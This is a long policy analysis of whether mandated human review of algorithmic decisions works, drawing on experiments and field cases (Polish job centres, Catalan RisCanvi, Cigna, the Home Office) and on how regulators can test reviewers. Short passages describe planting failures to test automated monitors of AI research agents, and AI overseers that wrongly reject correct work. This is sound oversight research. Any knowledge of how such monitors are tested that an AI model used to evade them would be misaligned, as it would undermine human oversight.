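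There is less evidence on delays and written reasons, since none of these trials tested either by itself. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of review articles, found that the reviews generally recommended countermeasures without synthesizing evidence on how well they worked. The time these features take is easier to estimate. A 30-second delay on each of 10,000 job applications would add up to 83 hours, and a recruiter could spend all of it on something other than reviewing the applications.

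Requiring people to give a reason only when they disagree with the system, as Hirona's software does, could even reduce the number of errors they catch, because following the recommendation is then less work. Requiring a reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that imbalance, but busy recruiters would probably start pasting the same sentence each time.

If recruiters have to judge each applicant before seeing the ranking tool's score, they must read every application, which the employer bought the tool to avoid. The employer could instead require this for a random sample of applicants. That would provide some independent judgments to compare with the tool's, but it would give applicants outside the sample no extra protection.

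### What overseers want from an interface

Most of these experiments gave people one case at a time and asked for a decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing a whole batch of cases. Its four workshops each had three participants, all of whom had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

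Most participants started by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. They couldn't finish and found the work frustrating. One said the layout looked like an ordinary exam, so "I reverted to old habits of grading". They then thought of better approaches, such as looking at extreme marks, unusual answers, or students who had narrowly failed.

When they designed their own screens, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. They also asked for information on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, highlights on the words that had earned marks, and a clear statement of their responsibilities. Two groups deliberately left out a compulsory accept-or-reject choice for each answer, because it would have drawn them back into marking everything. Many companies would present that choice as proof of oversight.

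The participants' feelings could also affect which errors they corrected. One mainly checked answers with full marks, where any correction would lower a student's grade, and felt bad about it. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. Similarly, a bank's reviewers might be more willing to correct wrongly refused loans than wrongly approved ones, or the reverse if the bank blames them for bad loans.

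Twelve people can't represent overseers in general, and the workshops didn't measure whether the new designs would help people catch more errors. Some of the designs might lead people to catch fewer. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance to make it feel like a coworker, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias.

### When people and AI do better together

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined the results of more than a hundred studies. It found that people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

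This is a demanding comparison. If a doctor scores 75% alone, the AI scores 90%, and the doctor with AI scores 85%, the combination counts as a loss even though the patient is better off than with the doctor alone. Later work on language models has found much the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one, although the studies vary and have a substantial risk of bias.

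Newer trials suggest that the design of the collaboration affects how much people gain. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but their version of the model compared its own reasoning with the doctor's, and doctors gained 7 to 10 points. Their AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group of doctors. Both trials used written cases, in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find them first.

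A clinician and an AI together can also be more accurate than either alone. In the knee study, the AI's accuracy was about 91%, and clinicians using it exceeded both that and their own unaided accuracy. The clinicians and the AI must often have made different mistakes, and the clinicians could look at the scan to decide which of them was right. The study is therefore one of the better arguments for keeping a clinician involved, even though it is also a warning about automation bias.

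The strongest result from real medical practice comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, which included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

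This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists who were also reading mammograms. The two studies differed in the number and type of errors. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, whereas the Swedish radiologists worked with a real product and whatever errors it made. If the software finds many cancers that people would have missed, it can occasionally mislead radiologists and still leave patients better off.

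The Swedish programme also used the AI to assign a second radiologist to the women it rated most likely to have cancer, rather than asking people to confirm thousands of finished decisions. The radiologists could check a marked area directly on the image, whereas a recruiter who sees a score of 38 has nothing comparable to check unless she opens the application.

The trial measured the whole screening programme, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. It is good evidence for this way of dividing the work, but much weaker evidence that a person who approves an AI's output will notice when that output is wrong.

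### What happens as systems improve

Reviewers have less reason to keep looking for mistakes when mistakes are rare. A loan officer who checks 100 recommendations a day will see ten errors a day if 10% are wrong, but only about one every two weeks if 0.1% are wrong. Bauer, who heads a compliance consultancy, argues that the ability to oversee a system "decays precisely when the system is good". He assumes this in a formal model and doesn't measure it, but it fits what is known about long, monotonous monitoring work.

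Better systems create a second problem, even for a reviewer whose attention never drops. In an invented example, an officer catches half of all wrong recommendations and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones.

| Wrong recommendations out of 10,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 410 fewer errors |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 49 more errors |

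Her skill is the same in both rows, but the second has many more correct recommendations for her to wrongly overturn. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than the person. Borrowers are still better off in the second row, with 149 errors instead of 590, but the officer's review no longer helps reduce errors.

But counting every error equally ignores who the errors affect. The 100 remaining mistakes might nearly all affect one group, such as recent immigrants, and an officer who knows to look for that could do a lot of good by checking only their files. This is a reason to send reviewers the cases where they are likely to know more than the system. The AI's own confidence score is an imperfect way to choose those cases, because it will leave out the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

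The experiments provide little evidence about how well people catch rare errors. In the two trials in Pakistan, half of the cases contained planted mistakes, and each doctor saw only six cases. A loan officer may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and after that long she could be considerably worse than the doctors at catching one.

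## What happens to mandated review in everyday work, and who answers for its failures?

In a real office nobody plants errors for reviewers to find, so researchers usually can't tell which of a reviewer's decisions were right. The main evidence from everyday work is the override rate, which doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. If a system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, a reviewer who corrects both errors has an override rate of 2%, and so does a reviewer who misses both and changes two correct results to wrong ones.

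### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. According to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, the software scored 24 pieces of information about each person. Some came from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to a preset option. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. People in the second profile could apply for the most help. In practice, job centres offered little to people in the third profile, who made up around 30% of the unemployed and included people with chronic illness, disabilities or addictions.

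The clerk could accept the proposed profile or change it. Early statistics suggested that clerks changed just under 1% of profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later put the figure below 4%. Both figures miss some disagreement, because some clerks chose their answers during the interview so that the software would produce the profile they wanted, and the system recorded those cases as agreement.

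Accurate profiles are a weak explanation for why the clerks rarely intervened. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and it later changed the split to 15, 70 and 15. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Those answers came from offices, and individual clerks may have thought differently, but they suggest that many clerks accepted results they didn't trust.

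AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change to the software's advice. The software also discouraged changes by requiring clerks to justify a decision only when they departed from its advice.

The Polish scheme itself gave the clerk the final say, and the ministry had presented the scheme as advisory. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018. Unemployed people had no right to learn the logic behind their profile, challenge it or demand that a person intervene. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because it found that parliament should have specified the data in a statute. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was real. The government then scrapped the system.

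### Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner about every six months on 10 items, or on 43 in the full version, and the software adds and subtracts points to produce a level of risk for outcomes such as violent reoffending. In an example from *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia's audit of the algorithm, the short version's score for violence inside prison goes up three points for a history of violence and two for a lack of money, and down three if the prisoner has already been sentenced. A total of five points means high risk.

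About 100 staff are validators, who decide whether the level fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that the validators' conclusion matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. His estimate is less reliable than a count. Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, says staff seem to accept the algorithm's evaluation by default in most cases.

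A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that. Dribia's figures give a rough idea of how often a validator would have had reason to disagree. About 7% of the released prisoners whom the researchers could follow returned to prison for a violent offence. The full version of RisCanvi labelled 28% of the people who returned for a violent offence high risk, and 10% of the people who did not.

| Out of 1,000 released prisoners | Labelled high risk | Labelled medium or low risk |
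|---|---|---|
| Returned for a violent offence | 19 | 49 |
| Did not | 93 | 839 |

In hindsight, 142 of these labels, or about 14%, were wrong. Validators who change at most 5% must therefore leave most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. But many of the 142 files probably contained no sign that the prediction was wrong. The audit examined the algorithm's results but not what staff did with them, so it can't show how many of the errors a careful validator should have caught.

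Following the algorithm may even be good judgment. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer version of RisCanvi on participants who included prison professionals. Participants predicted the risk in eleven cases. All except a control group then saw the algorithm's prediction for each case and could revise their own. People with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their predictions, compared with 13% for data scientists. The specialists' average accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though few of the differences between individual groups were statistically significant. One of the researchers had helped create RisCanvi, and the participants knew that no prisoner's release depended on their answers.

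Castillo Ocaranza, another member of that team, reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, validators who overrode it more often might mainly keep more people in prison.

The validators' role comes from the prison service's own protocol. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR "has a big hole for these cases", because the administration takes the score into account without being bound by it. Judges regard the administration as the decision-maker, which makes it very difficult for a prisoner to appeal the score. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish study of RisCanvi and of VioGén, a police tool for domestic violence cases, concludes that the AI Act's oversight mandate is ineffective in practice. The Act's duties for such systems start in December 2027, so that conclusion is premature, but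 the study describes the habits that the Act will have to change.

### The Home Office and Cigna

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action, including enforcement. In November 2024, the Guardian reported on documents about the tool obtained by Privacy International, a campaign group. Officials reportedly had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The Home Office replied that the tool only applies rules to organise work and that an official reviews every recommendation. It had a legal reason to keep that official, because UK data protection law has an exemption for meaningful human involvement.

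As with Hirona's recruitment software, disagreeing takes more work, but that can't show how often officials wrongly agreed. It is also reasonable to record why an official departs from a recommendation, because unexplained departures can hide favouritism.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system was simple sorting technology that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that patients had already received the care in question.

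The law did require human review in this case, since many states oblige an insurer to have a doctor decide before it refuses a claim as medically unnecessary. Nobody could read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not reviewing individual claims, however accurate the sorting was. This figure is much easier to interpret than a low override rate.

Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in 2025 the court let part of the case go ahead. States also tightened their rules. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves medical-necessity refusals for licensed professionals and bars AI from making them. An Arizona law in effect since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, using independent medical judgment. Both laws define the doctor's task more exactly than earlier rules did, but neither sets a minimum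 time per claim, so an insurer could still assign its doctors far too many claims.

### Why reviewers go along with the system

The same causes recur in very different workplaces. In this comparison, "vendor" means whoever designs the software. In Poland, in Catalonia and at Cigna, that was largely the organisation that used it.

| Cause | Where it appears | Does the vendor control it? |
|---|---|---|
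| Caseload | Polish clerks lacked time, and Cigna's doctors received claims in batches | Mostly no, though the vendor decides whether the software allows batch approval |
| Targets | A former Cigna medical director told ProPublica in 2024 that productivity scores rewarded haste, which Cigna disputed | No, but the vendor may supply the dashboard that ranks reviewers by speed |
| Unequal effort | The Home Office and the Polish software asked for reasons only from people who disagreed | Yes |
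| Blame for overriding | Polish clerks feared their supervisors | No |
| No access to the file or the reasons | Cigna's doctors signed without opening files, and the Polish formula was secret | Largely, though the deployer may restrict access or choose secrecy |

A vendor could quickly redesign the buttons to equalize effort, but this helps little if the clerk still has two minutes per person and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions. A vendor can also address missing reasons. Dribia, which audited RisCanvi, recommends a new model that would show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's score, so that staff could interpret the result. The audit also found that the existing software had no documentation and that any query about the code depended on one consultant at an outside supplier, so a validator would have had trouble finding out why a score looked odd.

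Even people whose entire job is checking can fail at it when there is too much to check. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a September report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. OpenAI hired them to help train its models, so no oversight law was involved. McClune also writes that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system, which matches what Polish clerks feared, but the article gives no figures on how common this is.

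Reviewers may also get worse with practice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which tools that gave people direct answers made them rely on the tool more over time. When the tool later gave wrong advice, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola, a social psychologist, argues that time pressure, targets and approval from superiors can make it rational to accept the output. If so, telling reviewers to concentrate harder won't help much.

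### Green's case against human-oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument that these mandates can do harm. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance and other documents about people's role in government decisions that use algorithms. Twenty restrict only "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

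Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because courts and welfare agencies already have a person who makes the final decision. The wording of these restrictions also lets an agency avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Laws that instead let people request a review afterwards put the burden on those the decision has already harmed.

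Green reads the research as showing that people are bad at choosing when to use discretion, so giving it to them doesn't solve the problem. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges regularly deviate from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges a counterexample in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

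A requirement for "meaningful" review usually means that the reviewer must have authority to disagree, understand the system, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have that authority, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists after training. Review is also difficult in principle, because agencies adopt an algorithm expecting it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

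The second half of the argument is that a mandate can let an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended, if the public wrongly believes that reviewers can catch the system's errors. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. It required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and relied on the judges' discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes.

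Green proposes moving the main safeguard to the institution, which would have to justify using the algorithm before adopting it. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

### Who takes the blame

Green's clearest example of shifted blame is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers made a bad mistake, but senior people had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

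The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that Green cites. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened.

A killing in a Catalan prison in March 2024 partly fits this pattern. According to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member*, the prisoner who killed a cook had punched another inmate four months earlier, and the prison's treatment board had not run a new RisCanvi assessment afterwards. Missing assessments were common. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in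 violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, or 79%, had no valid assessment at the time. When assessments are missing that often, the people who fund and manage them are more responsible than any single board. Even a new assessment might not have prevented the killing, because the score misses many violent prisoners.

Oversight mandates can create crumple zones by giving one person formal responsibility without enough time or information. Vendors' contract terms that leave every decision to the doctor have a similar effect, though no law requires them. The law can also shift responsibility toward the company that produces the output, as the Court of Justice did when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in its own right.

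Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. They also object to the word "loop" itself. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means sending them information, whereas in an engineer's control loop a person's action returns to the machine and changes what it does. A product page can suggest that a person has this kind of control when the software only keeps them informed.

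Their paper also identifies a legal incentive in the EU's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn. The directive left out systems in which a person played a role, so it would have rewarded companies for mentioning one. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. A vendor that can only describe its approve button would fail this test. The paper's argument is mainly about language, and it doesn't document a particular company humanwashing, so it can't show how widespread the practice is.

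### Why keep the mandate?

Most of this criticism judges reviewers by how many errors they catch and leaves out what they offer the person affected by the decision. Someone refused a benefit can tell an official that the form had no box for her circumstances, and the official can understand, answer and be asked for reasons. An algorithm doesn't offer that, even if it makes fewer mistakes on average. Unemployed Poles dealt with a clerk but had no right to make her reconsider. A named reviewer with a duty to reply would have improved their position even if most profiles had stayed the same. Green partly agrees, noting that decisions that depend on ethics or context need human judgment. But a reviewer is of little use to the person affected without the power to reopen the case and change the decision.

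Courts can also refuse to accept a token reviewer. Green wrote in 2022 that, read literally, laws on solely automated decisions don't apply if a human is even nominally involved. Since then, the Amsterdam appeal court has found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic, so the loophole is narrower in Europe than it looked. Uber had to defend its reviewers only because it had a legal duty that the drivers could enforce. But litigation is slow, and it helps only people who learn how the decision was made and can afford to challenge it.

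The third defence is that abolishing the duty would not produce better reviewers. A job centre with too few clerks would still have too few, and it could also take away their final say. Vendors would have less reason to build an override or show the inputs. The same software might end up making decisions with no review instead of poor review. Critics can answer that being open about automation has value, because it attracts the scrutiny that a nominal reviewer deflects. That is a fair point about systems that nobody would accept without a reviewer, but it is less persuasive about the many that organisations would buy anyway to save money.

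### How far the field evidence supports Green

The Polish and Cigna cases support the claim that human review often changes little. The Detroit case supports the claim about blame. The RisCanvi case shows that a person's formal role can keep a decision outside Article 22 even when that person nearly always agrees with the score.

There is much less evidence for Green's stronger claim, that people *cannot* do what the mandates require. Polish clerks were short of time and afraid of their supervisors, and Cigna's doctors worked through batches, but their employers created those conditions and could have changed them. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) finds from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also affect how well frontline staff oversee a system, whereas earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely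 on it. None of these workplaces shows what a well-resourced reviewer would achieve. The experiments with planted errors are better evidence for Green's claim, because people missed errors even when they had the file in front of them and no manager waiting.

The field cases also provide little evidence on whether overrides make decisions worse. The argument that they do relies on the American judges and laboratory studies, while the evidence from the Allegheny staff suggests the opposite. None of these cases can settle whether human oversight *caused* an agency to adopt a bad system. *Loomis* comes closest, because the court's approval depended on the judges' discretion. The Polish ministry wanted to ration scarce help and might well have introduced profiling regardless of the clerks' role.

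Green's survey covers governments. Green suggests that much of the analysis applies elsewhere, and the Cigna case shows that token review also happens in private firms, but the incentives differ. An insurer saves money when its doctors approve refusals quickly, so the problem may have less to do with misplaced trust in software than with an insurer that doesn't want its doctors to disagree. A bank loses money on every bad loan, so it has at least some reason to want its officers to catch the system's mistakes. These cases include no comparable override counts from banks or private recruiters, the deployers that the AI Act's rules on credit scoring and recruitment will affect most.

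The other gap concerns product design duties. The survey includes the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but mainly examines what such policies expect of the person reviewing a decision. Article 14 also sets requirements for what the vendor builds, and most of these cases had no separate vendor to hold to them. Green calls the possible gains from better design an open empirical question and mentions some promising ideas, such as having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A regulator that required equal effort to accept and to reject a suggestion would remove one of the causes found in Poland and at the Home Office. Neither the survey nor the field cases can show whether clerks would then correct more wrong profiles.

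## How could a regulator tell real review from a formality?

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the loan officers override 50. They might have caught all 50 errors, or they might have picked 50 files at random, which on average would have fixed 2.5 errors and reversed 47.5 correct recommendations.

| | Officers override exactly the wrong ones | Officers override at random |
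|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 2.5 |
| Correct results spoiled | 0 | 47.5 |
| Errors left | 0 | 95 |

An inspector who sees only the override rate can't tell the two teams apart, although the team that overrides at random leaves nearly twice as many errors as the software made by itself. A legal minimum for overrides wouldn't help, because officers could meet it by overriding files picked at random.

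The inspector needs two other figures: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject (the detection rate) and the share of correct outputs that they reject (the false-alarm rate). The perfect team has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while the random team scores 5% on both. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory treats people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones as separate from their general readiness to reject.

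One officer might catch 30% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of good recommendations, while a colleague catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. They are about equally good at telling errors from good recommendations. Each scores about 1.53 on the theory's usual measure, which converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and takes the difference. The colleague looks twice as good if only detection counts, but catches more errors only by rejecting more readily. Across these 1,000 files, the first officer would leave 54 errors and the colleague 115, including wrongful rejections, compared with 50 if there were no review.

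Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar problem in AI models that check other models' work. Their five AI overseers caught nearly all the errors in 19 compliance tasks. But some rejected correct work more often when it came with a more detailed record of its steps. A count of caught errors would not show this. People may react differently to such records.

### Planting known errors

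An auditor can measure the detection rate by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments. If the auditor plants 40 wrong recommendations and the officers catch 12, the observed detection rate is 30%, but their true rate for errors of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18% to 45% (the 95% interval).

If the regulator had set a pass mark of 40%, it couldn't confidently say this team had failed. With 10 planted errors and 3 caught, the interval would run from about 11% to 60%. With 400 planted and 120 caught, it would narrow to about 26% to 35%. Even these ranges are too narrow if one officer handled all the planted files, because the result then describes only that officer. An auditor who wants separate rates for four groups of borrowers needs enough planted errors in each group.

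The test measures how often reviewers catch the kinds of error that the auditor thought of. If the officers caught real errors equally often, they would correct about 15 of the 50, but real errors may be harder to see. To measure the false-alarm rate, the auditor also has to include files with recommendations known to be correct.

Regulators in other fields already test reviewers using cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two US examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known results alongside patients' samples, without being told those results in advance. Laboratories that don't do this risk sanctions.

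Pistillo and colleagues want governments to use the same method on companies whose AI agents do AI research, by measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

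The airport test is fairly safe because the weapon exists only on the screen, but planting errors in loan files can harm real applicants. If the auditor changes 40 applicants' results from "approve" to "refuse" and the officers miss 28, those 28 people wrongly lose loans unless someone steps in before the letters go out. The auditor could use fictitious applicants instead, but they take up time that real applicants need, and an officer may recognise them. AESIA keeps planted errors out of live use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is a little more permissive. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests planting anomalies regularly wherever this harms neither individuals nor the reviewers' performance.

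Planting errors also makes them more common. Adding 40 errors to a batch that already contains 50 nearly doubles the number, which may make the officers more alert than usual. The auditor could plant an error in only one of every 500 files, but would then need 20,000 files to plant 40 errors. An officer who handles 400 files a day would need 50 working days to get through them.

*Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from the UK regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" as an option. The organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to find out whether their input is meaningful.

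### Timing reviews and rechecking them

A regulator can use staffing figures to work out how long officers have for each case, then time how long it takes to read a file. A bank officer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. If the bank's own trainers need four minutes to read a file, she can't be reading every file. The regulator can establish this without knowing which decisions were wrong.

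Review time is much more reliable for identifying a formality than for confirming a real review. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim was too short for a real review, but an officer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be doing something else. A single minimum review time wouldn't suit every task either. The clinicians in the knee-scan study needed less than ten seconds per reading with AI and were nearly always right. Averages can also hide a sensible division of effort. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 380 easy files can spend about 21 minutes on each of the other 20 and still average 72 seconds per file.

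A regulator can sometimes identify a formality from the workflow alone. The ICO could class one-click rejections of low-scored candidates as solely automated without showing that any of those candidates deserved the job. This works in flagrant cases, but it can't establish whether a manager who opens every file for thirty seconds is reviewing it.

In less obvious cases, an auditor can recheck decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of these decisions for rubber-stamping. The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

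Auditing 10% of the files where the loan officers agreed with the software would distinguish the two teams. Each team agreed 950 times, so each sample would contain 95 files. The perfect team's sample would contain no errors, while the random team's would contain about five, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. At twenty minutes a file, each sample would take one person about 32 hours. The auditor would have to judge each file before seeing the software's recommendation, or the same automation bias could affect the audit.

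### Checklists against experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible compliance tests, ranging from simple checklists to experiments on real reviewers.

| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester does | Confirms, for example, that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists | Has reviewers oversee the system for a set period and counts the errors they detect and override correctly |
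| What it can establish | The company has provided the features, training and instructions | These reviewers caught a certain share of errors under these conditions |
| What it can't establish | Anybody catches an error | Other reviewers would do as well, or the same ones after a software update |
| Main cost | An auditor's time | Participants, and specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, often for several studies |

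Adding requirements to a checklist, such as the skills a reviewer must have or the maximum length of a shift, can still leave open whether the review is real or a formality. The EDPS's checklist goes further than most because it includes a question about whether the organisation measures error detection. But it sets no passing score, and the EDPS presents it as a self-assessment tool, not a formal compliance test.

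The paper suggests starting with the checklist and running an experiment wherever it leaves doubt. This would save a lot of money. But a system with good paperwork can pass the checklist even when its reviewers catch very little, so a regulator would also need to test some well-documented systems at random.

Neither method works well without agreement on what counts as an error. The paper points out that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an override might make lending fairer under one definition and less fair under another. It also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can argue afterwards that its own was the best available. Small businesses without a compliance department may instead avoid AI altogether if they can't tell what the law requires. A regulator could address after-the-fact explanations by making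 companies state in advance which errors their reviewers should catch, and how often.

### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It judges oversight by its results, meaning how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

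- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** the person relies on good outputs and corrects bad ones, ideally until the two together do better than either alone.

A regulator would need different tests for handover, detection and synergy. For handover, it could give the system cases it can't handle and check whether they reach a person in time. For detection, it could plant errors and check whether the reviewer catches them. Synergy needs the most expensive study, because researchers must measure the person alone and the system alone as well as the two together.

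The framework also divides oversight among several people. In its hiring example, the hiring manager checks individual applicants, technicians watch for shifts in scores between groups, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. A manager who sees one applicant at a time could easily miss that non-native speakers score four points lower on average. If a regulator tests only managers, it may blame them for missing something only the technicians could have found.

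Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who monitors what, how they assess risk and when they intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is worth discovering before launch. But a completed template describes only how oversight is supposed to work. The template has space for measurable results such as lower error rates, yet the hiring example gives none for oversight and lets people intervene at their own discretion. A regulator could use the template to decide what to test, but would still have to do the testing.

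### A person in every decision, or one who steps in

Most of these tests assume that somebody reviews each case. Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor who steps in only when needed may protect people better than one who reviews every case. The two roles can look alike on screen. An officer who must click "approve" before a refusal goes out takes part in every decision, while an officer who has ten minutes to click "stop" is a supervisor.

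Whether stepping in works better depends largely on whether reviewers know where to look. Suppose the lender has 20 hours of staff time for its 1,000 files. The figures in this table are invented.

| Use of the 20 hours | Wrong recommendations among the files reviewed | Share caught | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files, 72 seconds each | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 200 well-chosen files, 6 minutes each | 40 | 75% | 30 |
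| 200 random files, 6 minutes each | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |

The lender gains from selecting files only if the 200 contain more than 20 of the 50 errors. It can estimate this by also checking a random sample of the files it left out.

Baum and Laux also acknowledge that supervisors who work with a system for years may come to judge risk by the system's criteria, which makes them less able to challenge it. They add that someone who reviews logs weekly can improve later decisions but can't stop a refusal that has already gone out. If the same person has to run the process and oversee it, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at a higher level and a screen that shows where that person's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

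The GDPR can discourage the review design that catches more errors. A lender that reviews 200 files and lets the software decide the other 800 is making solely automated decisions about those 800, so it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. A lender whose officers spend 72 seconds on every file has a better chance of avoiding Article 22, even if they catch half as many errors.

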